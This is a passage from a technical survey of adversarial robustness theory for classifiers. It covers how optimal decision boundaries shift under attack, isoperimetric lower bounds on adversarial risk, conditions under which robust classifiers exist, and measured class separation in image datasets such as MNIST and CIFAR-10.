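Dobriban and colleagues find that with three classes, a slight change in the parameters can make the optimal classifier abruptly stop predicting one class, which doesn't happen with two classes or without an attacker. In their example, the classes are three normal distributions in a row, with 30% of the data in the middle one and 35% in each of the others. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but a rule that never predicts that class has a lower adversarial risk.

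Whether balanced classes avoid a trade-off also depends on the norm. Suppose that one feature has means ±1 in the two classes, a hundred other features have means ±0.15, and every feature has independent noise of variance 1. The Bayes classifier weights all 101 features by their means and has a standard risk of 0.036. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can change every feature at once and more than cancel the signal in each weak one, which raises the Bayes classifier's risk to 0.489. To find the best linear classifier against this attacker, the rule of Dobriban and colleagues moves each mean towards zero by ε and drops any feature whose mean would cross zero, which leaves only the strong feature. The adversarial risk falls to 0.212, and the standard risk rises to 0.159. The boundary rotates instead of shifting, and the adversarial risk falls by far more than in the ℓ2 examples at moderate radii.

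*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) finds the same dependence on the norm for a different attacker, who may shift the whole test distribution by a limited average amount. Among linear classifiers for two normal distributions, the same one minimises both risks if changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

### Unequal spreads

The boundary moves furthest in Frank's examples when the classes differ in spread instead of location. Let both classes have mean 0, let class 0 have the larger standard deviation, σ0 > σ1, and let the weighted density of class 1 be higher at 0. The Bayes classifier then predicts class 1 on an interval around 0 and class 0 outside it. Write b for the right-hand end of the interval. Under attack, the slope is zero where p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε). With weights w0 and w1, taking logarithms gives

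(b − ε)²/σ1² − (b + ε)²/σ0² = 2K, where K = ln(w1σ0 / (w0σ1)).

Write u = 1/σ1² and v = 1/σ0². Expanding the squares turns this into a quadratic equation in b, whose larger root is

b = [ε(u + v) + √(4ε²uv + 2(u − v)K)] / (u − v).

The smaller root is a local maximum of the risk. Frank also compares the interval from −b to b with the one-sided and constant rules and finds that the interval is the best classifier for every attack radius. A constant rule is never best here because class 0 remains more likely far enough from the centre, even after the attacker has shifted both classes.

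For equal weights, σ1 = 1 and σ0 = 2, the best boundary is at 1.360 without an attacker and at 2.348 for ε = 0.5, so it moves outward by almost twice the attack radius. At this ε, the Bayes classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.519, which is worse than always guessing one class. Moving the boundary lowers the adversarial risk to 0.455 but raises the standard risk from 0.339 to 0.389.

The term outside the square root in the formula moves the boundary by ε(u + v)/(u − v), which is always more than ε and grows without limit as the two spreads become equal. With σ1 = 1 and σ0 = 1.1, the boundary moves by more than ten times the attack radius. Two classes with nearly equal spreads have nearly equal densities over a wide range, so a small change in the objective can move the boundary a long way with little loss of accuracy.

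### How far the boundary can move in general

Frank identifies two situations in which, on a line, the best boundary always has a Bayes boundary point within ε:

- The inputs are uniform on an interval, the class densities are continuous, and they cross at finitely many points.
- The label of every input is certain, and the total density is continuous and positive on an interval.

A weaker result applies to more distributions. If one density rises and the other falls within 2ε on both sides of a crossing, the slope of the adversarial risk is zero at some point within ε of the crossing. The two classes with unequal spreads fail this condition because both densities fall at the crossing. The two classes with unequal weights meet it only for small ε. Their threshold moves by 0.424ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds ε when ε is above 0.576.

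Accuracy falls only by a limited amount when the boundary moves a short distance. Suppose that the Bayes and adversarial Bayes classifiers both consist of M intervals, that corresponding ends are within ε of each other, and that neither density exceeds K. Frank shows that the standard risk then rises by at most 4εMK. This bound is very loose for the unequal weights at ε = 0.5, where it allows a rise of 0.56 but the actual rise is 0.016. It is useful because it shows that the loss goes to zero as ε does.

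Frank also proves that if the data fill an interval and no label is certain, the best classifier becomes no more complicated as the attacker gets stronger. Neither the number of intervals it assigns to class 1 nor the number it assigns to class 0 can increase with ε.

In higher dimensions, the sharpest general bounds are those of Morris and colleagues, of order √ε in general and of order ε for a smooth Bayes boundary. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

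- **Continuous densities with no empty space.** Both densities are continuous, and their sum is positive everywhere. Near the Bayes boundary they also change at a bounded rate.
- **A clean crossing.** Close to the Bayes boundary, the gap between the two densities is at least some constant c times the distance from the boundary. This rules out a second Bayes classifier and also a crossing at which the densities part too slowly.
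- **A boundary without cusps.** Near each of its points, the Bayes boundary is the graph of a function with bounded slope. Corners are allowed.
- **Smoothness, for the stronger bound only.** In the ℓ2 norm, the direction perpendicular to the boundary turns at a bounded rate, so there are no corners. For other norms the condition takes a different form, and against an ℓ∞ attacker a cube counts as smooth.

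How far the best boundary moves depends most on how the class densities cross at the clean boundary. Suppose the data lie on a line and the gap between the densities grows only as c times the cube of the distance from the crossing, while the total density has slope p′ there. After a shift of s, the slope of the adversarial risk for attack radius ε is roughly cs³ + εp′, so the best shift has size about (ε|p′|/c)^(1/3). If ε = 0.001 and |p′| = c, the shift is about 0.1, a hundred times the attack radius.

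For a smooth Bayes boundary, Morris and colleagues sketch the argument by assuming that the adversarial Bayes boundary is also smooth. Suppose the adversarial Bayes region extends outside the Bayes region, and let D be the largest distance it extends.

1. At the point that sticks out furthest, the new boundary cannot bend away from the Bayes region more sharply than the old boundary does. A move of the boundary there exposes and protects strips whose areas differ by a factor of at most about 1 + Cε.
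2. The slope of the adversarial risk must be zero at this point. Together with step 1, this means that p1/p0 is at least 1 − Cε there, for some constant C.
3. The point lies outside the Bayes region, where class 0 is the denser class. By the clean crossing, p1/p0 is at most 1 − cD, with c adjusted for the size of the densities.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give D ≤ (C/c)ε.

Nobody has shown that the adversarial Bayes boundary is smooth in general, so the full proof avoids assuming it. The proof removes a ball from the region and shows that this would lower the adversarial risk if the region stuck out too far.

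The boundary can move farther at a corner because rounding the corner off shortens the boundary. Cutting a right-angled corner in the plane back by a distance r reduces boundary error by order εr. It also misclassifies an area of order r², on which the densities differ by order r, so standard risk rises by order r³. The two changes balance when r is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues use this calculation to argue that √ε is the right order. It is good evidence but not a proof, because it considers only one family of rounded corners and approximates the boundary error by ordinary length.

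An earlier theorem by Morris and Murray bounded the distance by a constant times ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost uninformative in high dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 100, this power is 0.96, while √ε is 0.1. The new bounds have exponents that don't depend on the dimension, though their constants still do. In the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to d, so for data with thousands of coordinates the bound is informative only at very small radii.

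### When the classes cross in many places

The results so far fix a distribution and let ε shrink. Eventually ε is much smaller than any feature of the boundary, so each piece of the boundary moves separately. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead takes the worst distribution in a broad family for each value of ε, and that distribution can have regions just small enough to cause trouble at that ε. Two numbers describe the family. Let η(x) be the probability of class 1 at x.

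- The smoothness β limits how fast η can change. For β ≤ 1, moving a distance s changes η by at most a constant times s^β. Larger values of β also restrict the derivatives of η. If the smoothness differs between coordinates, β stands here for the lowest value.
- The margin exponent α limits how often the label is close to a coin toss. The probability of inputs where η is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α means fewer near-ties.

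The data have a density on the d-dimensional unit cube that lies between two positive constants, and the attacker's perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm. The lower bounds also require some joint restrictions on α and β, since a function that is too smooth cannot cross 1/2 while avoiding near-ties.

Excess adversarial risk is within a factor of two of excess standard risk plus boundary susceptibility, and a small region can add to either term. Suppose that class 0 is more likely in a region of width h surrounded by class 1, and that η is below 1/2 there by about h^β. A classifier can erase the region by predicting class 1 throughout, which adds about h^β × h = h^(β+1) to the standard risk. If it keeps the region, it needs a boundary there, and the inputs within ε of that boundary add about ε to the susceptibility. Erasing the region adds less than keeping it if h is less than about ε^(1/(β+1)).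 For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.1, ten times the attack radius.

The worst distribution has as many regions of the break-even width as the margin condition permits, which is about h^(αβ−1). Each costs about ε whatever the classifier does with it. Multiplying the two gives the lowest possible excess adversarial risk for this distribution, even for someone who knows it exactly:

- If αβ < 1, it is of order ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), which is larger than ε.
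- If αβ > 1, a single boundary is enough to produce the worst case, and the order is ε.
- If αβ = 1, the order is ε for β ≤ 1 and ε log(e/ε) for β > 1.

The exponents depend only on how smooth η is in its least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in the other coordinates makes η easier to estimate from data, but does not reduce the order of the loss an attack causes.

A classifier that must stay very close to the Bayes classifier's accuracy has to keep small regions that it would be more robust without. The paper calculates how much robustness this loses when β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. The table gives the result for β = 1 and α = 1/2 with unlimited data, where B is the largest excess standard risk allowed. The last column omits constant factors.

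| Allowed excess standard risk B | Order of excess adversarial risk | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε^(3/2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 |
| From ε^(3/2) to ε^(3/4) | ε B^(−1/3) | 0.046 at B = 0.01 |
| Above ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |

Giving up some accuracy therefore lowers the order of the excess adversarial risk, but for a fixed distribution with a few clean crossings the gain is only of order ε². The results are compatible because the worst distribution here changes with ε, with more and narrower regions as ε shrinks.

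With finite data, the same conflict appears between the best rates for the two risks. For one-dimensional inputs with the same α and β, a sample of size n and an attack radius of n^(−1/2), the best achievable excess standard risk is of order n^(−1/2), and the best achievable excess adversarial risk is of order n^(−3/8). A method that attains the best rate for standard risk on every distribution in the class can do no better than n^(−1/3) for adversarial risk. Both adversarial rates go to zero, and their ratio is only n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, so the conflict is hardly a practical concern in this example.

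The calculation also suggests a cell width for training methods that estimate η by fitting polynomials within small cells. When the attack radius is the limiting factor, the cells should be about ε^(1/(β+1)) wide, so that regions not worth keeping disappear. For adversarial regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, cells of width ε are enough.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

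In these worst cases the attacker can use every direction in which the data vary. Many datasets vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) quotes estimates that the MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, lie on a surface of about 14 dimensions. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values, are estimated to lie on a surface of about 35 dimensions.

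Javanmard and Mehrabi study how this affects the trade-off in a model where a hidden vector z with k coordinates determines an input x with d coordinates. In the simplest version, x = Wz for a fixed matrix W, and z follows one of two normal distributions depending on the class. They also study versions that apply an increasing function to each coordinate of Wz, and versions in which the probability of one label rises as z moves in a particular direction.

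The smallest factor by which W stretches any direction determines how far an attacker can move z. If W stretches every direction by a factor m, an attacker who moves x by ε in the ℓ2 norm moves the corresponding z by at most ε/m. If each coordinate of x also has noise of variance 1, then m = √(d/k), so the attack becomes weaker as the number of coordinates d grows relative to the number of hidden dimensions k.

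For the classes with weights 0.7 and 0.3, setting d to 25 times k and keeping ε = 0.5 gives the attacker an effective radius of 0.1. The best threshold along the line through the hidden means then moves only from −0.424 to −0.471, compared with −0.847 before. The trade-off weakens because the classes are now five times as far apart in input space, while the attack radius is unchanged.

Javanmard and Mehrabi prove the general version. For an ℓp attacker with p ≥ 2, the boundary error of the Bayes classifier goes to zero if

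ε d^(1/2 − 1/p) / (smallest stretch factor of W) → 0 as d grows.

The Bayes classifier is then nearly optimal under attack too, because the adversarial risk of any classifier is at least the lowest standard risk. For an ℓ∞ attacker, however, the numerator contains √d, because the attacker can change all the coordinates at once. Its total strength therefore grows with d, just as the distance between the classes does. With a stretch factor of √(d/k), the condition becomes ε√k → 0, so adding coordinates no longer helps by itself.

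A classifier benefits from low-dimensional structure only if it combines many coordinates. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate. Its boundary error stays above a positive constant for any d and k, because the attacker needs to change only that coordinate.

Adversarial training can find such a classifier without knowing W, at least in the linear case. For a linear rule with coefficient vector θ and an ℓ2 attacker, the worst alteration lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times the length of θ. Any part of θ that points away from the surface adds to this length without changing the scores of the training examples, so the minimiser has no such part. Javanmard and Mehrabi use this to prove that the boundary error of the adversarially trained rule also goes to zero under the stretch condition. Ordinary training has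 no comparable penalty on that part of θ. In simulations with 300 examples and 100 coordinates, the boundary error fell towards zero as k decreased, for this linear model and for three nonlinear versions that the theorem does not cover.

Like Richardson and Weiss, they tested the Bayes classifier on images drawn from probability models, using mixtures of low-dimensional normal distributions fitted to the zeros and sixes in MNIST. The classifier's adversarial risk approached its standard risk as the models became lower-dimensional. This test is weaker than the theorem because the attacks targeted a neural network trained on the same images instead of the Bayes classifier, so the measured risk is only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk.

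### From a known distribution to a trained network

The minimum adversarial risk over all classifiers is also a lower bound for neural networks. On the data with weights 0.7 and 0.3, no network can have an adversarial risk below 0.253 at ε = 0.5, regardless of its size or training.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for two normal distributions on a line, a classifier built from sufficiently wide intervals can have adversarial risk close to the Bayes risk only if it is close to a single threshold. A deep network's extra flexibility brings no benefit on such data.

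Adversarial training may not reach the minimum adversarial risk, because it replaces the count of errors with a smoother, usually convex loss. Frank cites follow-up work proving that, for data with a density, driving a convex adversarial loss to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the adversarial risk to its minimum only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. In the uniform example with label probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the adversarial Bayes classifier is not essentially unique at any positive attack radius, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

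Simulations with a known distribution can measure the shortfall directly. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* compared a method based on local polynomials with two kinds of adversarially trained network. In simulations with 200 to 600 examples and a rough two-dimensional η, the polynomial method had a lower adversarial risk at small and moderate radii. The gap was small on real measurements of 569 breast tumours, where the average test error over 17 attack radii was 6.4% for the polynomial method and 6.8% and 7.0% for the networks, with standard errors of about 0.2 points. Nobody knows the lowest achievable risk for the tumour data, unlike the simulated data, so we can use these figures to rank the methods but not to tell how much of the remaining error any training method could remove.

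## Theorems that no classifier can be robust

For some distributions, we can prove a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier without finding the best one. The bounds follow from geometry, because in many high-dimensional distributions nearly every input lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If a classifier's error region has non-negligible probability, then nearly every input lies close to an error.

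### Isoperimetry and concentration of measure

Of all flat shapes with area 1, the circle has the shortest edge, about 3.54 compared with 4 for the square. This is the oldest isoperimetric inequality. Growing a shape to include its neighbourhood, all the points within a small distance ε of it, adds an area of about ε times the length of its edge. So among shapes of area 1, the circle also gains the least area when grown by ε.

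Similar inequalities hold for probability. On a sphere with the uniform distribution, a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane, gains least. If the sphere has radius 1, a hemisphere grown by 0.1 covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions, but all but about two parts in a hundred million in 3,072 dimensions. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/55, and almost the whole surface lies within 0.1 of the hemisphere's edge. Any other set that covers half the surface gains at least as much, so nearly every point lies within 0.1 of that set.

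Not every distribution has concentration of measure, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetric arguments about robustness are useful only if one restricts the distribution.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that the inputs follow the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, so that every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let E be an error region with probability m, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a single standard normal number is below t. Then

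P(E grown by ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε).

The inequality follows from the one for spheres:

1. Take a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, with N much larger than d. Of all subsets with a given share of its surface, a cap gains least when one grows it.
2. Pick a random point on this sphere and keep only its first d coordinates. As N increases, their distribution approaches the standard normal.
3. Let E* be the set of points on the sphere whose first d coordinates lie in E. Its share of the surface approaches m. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so any point within ε of E* has its first d coordinates within ε of E. The probability of E grown by ε is therefore at least the share of E* grown by ε.
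4. By step 1, that share is at least what a cap of share m would reach. For large N, this cap consists of the points with one coordinate below Φ⁻¹(m), and growing it raises the limit to Φ⁻¹(m) + ε.

The two sides are equal if E is a half-space. The bound does not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of an input grows with d. For a classifier with 1% standard risk, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error in any dimension. A typical input in 3,072 dimensions has length about 55, so for half of all inputs an attacker needs a change of only about 4% of the input's length.

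The inequality also limits how large the standard risk can be after training if the error-region risk is to stay below a given level. The last column of the table gives the largest standard risk compatible with an error-region risk of 5%.

| ε | Lowest error-region risk at 1% standard risk | Standard risk needed for 5% error-region risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.41% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.013% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.00017% |

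At ε = 2, a classifier may make at most about one error in 7,500 inputs. On such data, adversarial training can reduce the lower bound on adversarial risk only by reducing the standard risk. If the standard risk stays at 1%, training can at best rearrange the errors into a half-space.

For adversarial risk with the original labels, the inequality applies to each class separately if each class is normal with variance 1. In the earlier example with means at −1 and 1, the threshold at 0 attains the limit because the errors on each class fill a half-space. Total adversarial risk can still fall if errors move from one class to the other. This is how the best threshold for classes with weights 0.7 and 0.3 reduced adversarial risk while raising standard risk.

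Copies of a photograph with Gaussian noise added are normally distributed, although photographs in general are not. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to such copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values moves an image by about 5.5. If the classifier errs on 1% of the copies, at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error. For the five image classifiers tested, the measured distances to an error were close to the largest possible at their error rates. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased these distances mainly because the network made fewer errors in noise.

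### Limits that start from an error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction m of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

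A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Networks with very different architectures came close to the theoretical limit throughout training, so rearranging their errors would have gained little.

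Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar limit for uniformly random strings of n bits, where the attacker flips bits. Here the sets that grow least are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a given number of flips of a fixed string. For large n, the number of flips that raises the error-region risk from m to m′ is at most about

√n (Φ⁻¹(m′) − Φ⁻¹(m)) / 2.

This is the Gaussian formula with each flip counted as a step of 2/√n. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips, which is 117 bits when n = 10,000.

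Exact isoperimetric inequalities are rare, but a robustness limit doesn't need one. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use only the concentration function α(b), the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. If the standard risk exceeds α(b₁), the error-region risk exceeds 1/2 at radius b₁ and is at least 1 − α(b₂) at radius b₁ + b₂. The proof is short:

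1. Suppose that the error region grown by b₁ had probability at most 1/2. The rest of the space, S, would then have probability at least 1/2.
2. By the definition of α, all but α(b₁) of the probability lies within b₁ of S. The error region has more probability than α(b₁), so some error lies within b₁ of a point in S.
3. That point then belongs to the grown error region and not to S, which is a contradiction. The grown region therefore has probability above 1/2, and growing it by another b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂).

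The theorem covers, among others, all inputs made of n independent parts, whatever the distribution of each part. An attacker who can replace whole parts needs to change only on the order of √n of them. The constants are worse than those from exact inequalities. In the families studied, with inputs scaled to a typical size of about 1, the adversarial risk approaches 1 even as the attack radius shrinks to 0, unless the standard risk falls exponentially with the dimension.

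Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, requires concentration only within a class and keeps the original labels. The theorem covers normal distributions, other log-concave densities and many distributions on curved surfaces. If a classifier errs on a share m of a class with noise level σ, the share of the class that remains safe at radius ε is at most

exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/m)))² / (2σ²)),

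once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/m)). For m = 1%, this guarantees successful attacks on half the class at about 4.2σ, where the exact Gaussian bound gives 2.33σ. An ℓ∞ attacker in 3,072 dimensions needs to change each coordinate by only 0.076σ, because many small changes add up to a large ℓ2 change.

None of these theorems limits a classifier that makes no errors at all.

### Limits for classifiers without errors

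Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, replace the assumption about errors with one about density. Suppose that a class lies on the unit sphere in n dimensions and that its density is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. If the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to this class, the share of the class that it misclassifies or that an attacker can fool it on is at least

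1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The classifier assigns at least half of the sphere to other classes. Expanding that region by a distance ε makes it cover all but a fraction of at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Only inputs outside the expanded region are safe, so an input from the class is safe with probability at most V times that fraction.

The bound depends strongly on V. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, V = 10 gives a bound of 0.87, while V = 100 gives a bound below zero, which is uninformative.

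Suppose ten equally common classes divide the sphere into equal parts, with uniform density in each, so that V = 10. If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can make it misclassify nearly every point in that class. At most one class can be assigned more than half the sphere, so the adversarial risk of any classifier is at least about 0.9. Adversarial training therefore cannot do noticeably better than always predicting the same class, which has a risk of 0.9.

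This limit holds only with the original labels: a classifier that knows the ten regions has an error-region risk of zero.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for the unit cube, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct its exponent in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In the corrected version, the share of the class that an ℓ2 attacker can reach is at least 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the largest value of the class density. For U = 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1 can reach 99% of the class, although the cube's diagonal is 55 in 3,072 dimensions. The same bound holds for an ℓ∞ attacker, but it is uninformative at ε = 8/255. No strong general bound is possible at that radius, because the earlier rule that splits the cube on its first coordinate is hard to attack there.

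Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function g turns a standard normal vector z with d coordinates into an image. Suppose that a step of length s in z changes the image by at most Ls. If no predicted class has probability above 1/2, the share of images whose prediction an attacker can change with a perturbation of size η is at least

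1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the typical norm of z, about √d, then 2L is a small change whenever L is much smaller than √d. The underlying isoperimetric bound is exact when g stretches all distances by exactly L and the classes correspond to half-spaces of z. So in this model the most robust boundaries are flat in z, even if they look complicated in image space.

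The theorem also applies to human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can fool people too, or no smooth generator with many hidden dimensions describes natural images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend such arguments to attackers who want one particular wrong answer. In the Gaussian case, if a classifier gives that answer on 0.1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.09 of an input that gets it. Requiring a particular wrong answer therefore makes the attack only a little harder.

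The table shows which label each theorem compares with the prediction at the altered input x′.

| Theorem | Data | The attack succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from | Limits error-free classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Concentric spheres | The true label of x′ | No |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniformly random bits | The true label of x′ | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | The true label of x′ | No |
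| Dohmatob | Concentration within a class | The true label of x | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | The true label of x | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of a normal vector | The prediction at x | Yes |

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to convolutional networks with random weights rather than to all classifiers.

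### When robust classifiers exist

People easily recognise objects in slightly altered photographs, so at least one robust classifier of natural images seems to exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain that this is possible because a class of images may occupy a tiny volume. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is nearly the opposite property. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".

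Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an ℓ2 adversarial risk of at most δ at radius ε only if at least one class is localised. A class is localised if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is a constant. The inputs from a class that no perturbation of size up to ε can cause to be misclassified lie in the region the classifier assigns to that class, shrunk by ε. In high dimensions, this shrinking removes almost all the volume. A unit ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%.

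Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues also require separation. If each class k has a set containing at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. This classifier expands each class's set by ε and predicts class k on the expanded set for k, with a rule for assigning points where the expanded sets overlap.

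In one of their examples, one class makes up half the data and lies in a cap around a point P on the unit sphere, with distances from P uniform between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. With the boundary at the edge of the cap, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can fool the classifier on half the inputs in the cap, so the adversarial risk is about 0.25 in high dimensions. Moving the boundary out to a distance of 0.5 from P prevents all those attacks. It allows almost no new ones, because the other class has practically no probability that close to P, so the risk falls nearly to zero.

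This doesn't contradict the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, which depends on the largest density, V. The density of the cap class is infinite at P, so the bound is uninformative. More generally, a class confined to a share v of the sphere has V of at least 1/v. If v shrinks exponentially with the dimension, V can grow faster than the exponential term in the bound falls.

The theorems that assume a classifier makes some errors are compatible with robust classifiers for a different reason. If two equally common classes are a distance D apart, expanding one by less than D adds no probability. The concentration function is then 1/2, so the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies only to classifiers with a standard risk above 1/2.

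Each class can still be concentrated within itself, as in the concentric spheres dataset. A boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors and has zero adversarial risk for ε below 0.15. But in 500 dimensions, if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Both the positive and negative theorems therefore apply to this dataset, since a robust classifier exists but high accuracy alone does not make a classifier robust.

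High dimension alone does not make data vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues consider replacing every pixel of an image with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies all ℓ2 distances by b, and they prove that the limit on robustness grows by the same factor. The density bound rises along with the number of dimensions, and the two effects cancel.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that natural image classes are localised enough to make the cube bound uninformative, although attacks on the networks they trained became easier at higher resolution. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness, related to that of Pal and colleagues, but it applies to a given classifier on a finite sample.

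### Gains above the floor

A trained classifier may be far above the floor, even when the floor is high. For standard normal inputs in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that errs whenever any coordinate exceeds 4.51 has a standard risk of 1%. At ε = 1, the attacker succeeds whenever any coordinate exceeds 3.51, so the error-region risk is about 50%. If the errors filled a half-space instead, with the same standard risk, the error-region risk would be 9.2%. Training could therefore remove four-fifths of the error-region risk without changing the standard risk, but it could not go below 9.2% at that standard risk.

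Determining whether such a gain is available requires comparing the classifier with the floor, as Gilmer and colleagues did. Their networks on the spheres had little room to improve, but on MNIST they constructed an error set that was about as large as a trained network's and, on average, about five times farther from the data.

Even when a much better classifier exists, training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a modest amount of data is enough to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find one. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through estimated averages.

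*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) proves a positive result for Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm finds a classifier with adversarial risk at most opt + O(Kε), where opt is the lowest standard risk among classifiers whose boundary susceptibility is at most Kε at every radius ε. The guarantee is informative only if ε is well below 1/K, which is much smaller than the typical input norm √d, so it does not conflict with the lower bounds at larger radii.

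The algorithm is a form of adversarial training that doesn't have to search for attacks. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra coordinate a stands for the attack radius, and requires Q to rise with a at least as fast as it changes with x in any direction. If this holds everywhere, Q(x′, 0) lies between Q(x, −ε) and Q(x, ε) for every x′ within ε of x, so the difference between those two values bounds how much an attacker can change the output. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average and smooths the polynomial afterwards. Its running time is the dimension d raised to a power of roughly 1/ε², which is polynomial in d for a fixed radius but far too slow for image data.

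## Measurements of real datasets

Nobody knows the weighted densities p0 and p1 for photographs, so researchers cannot compute the lowest adversarial risk or check directly whether an impossibility theorem applies. They have instead used samples to estimate how far apart the classes are, how much they overlap under attack, and how fast an error region grows.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation of four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some of the ImageNet classes). For every training image, and then for every test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances next to 2ε, since an attacker can move each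 of two images by up to ε.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training-set figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 examples, because one image appears twice with different labels and another is extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. Duplicates with different labels make the separation zero, but there are too few of them to affect the adversarial risk much. The MNIST classes are also more than 2ε apart at ε = 0.3, the radius Mądry and colleagues used, but not at ε = 0.4.

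If the whole distribution is separated like this, the nearest-class rule described earlier has zero adversarial risk. Yang and colleagues show that this rule can be built from class scores that change slowly near the data. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification comes from current training methods, not the data.

This conclusion requires the distribution to be separated, and a sample can be widely separated even when the classes touch. In the earlier example, inputs are spread uniformly over the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions, and the label depends on whether the average coordinate exceeds 1/2. The Bayes classifier there has an adversarial risk of at least 0.92 at ε = 8/255. Yet in a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest two from different classes are almost certainly more than 0.9 apart, which is four times the separation measured in CIFAR-10.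 The distance is this large because two random inputs nearly always differ by more than 0.9 in at least one of their 3,072 coordinates.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish separation for the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. The test sets support only a narrower claim. If none of 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images do. The share of new images within 2ε of some possible image from another class could still be large, as it is in the cube. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 44% on attacked test images.

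### Overlap as a matching problem

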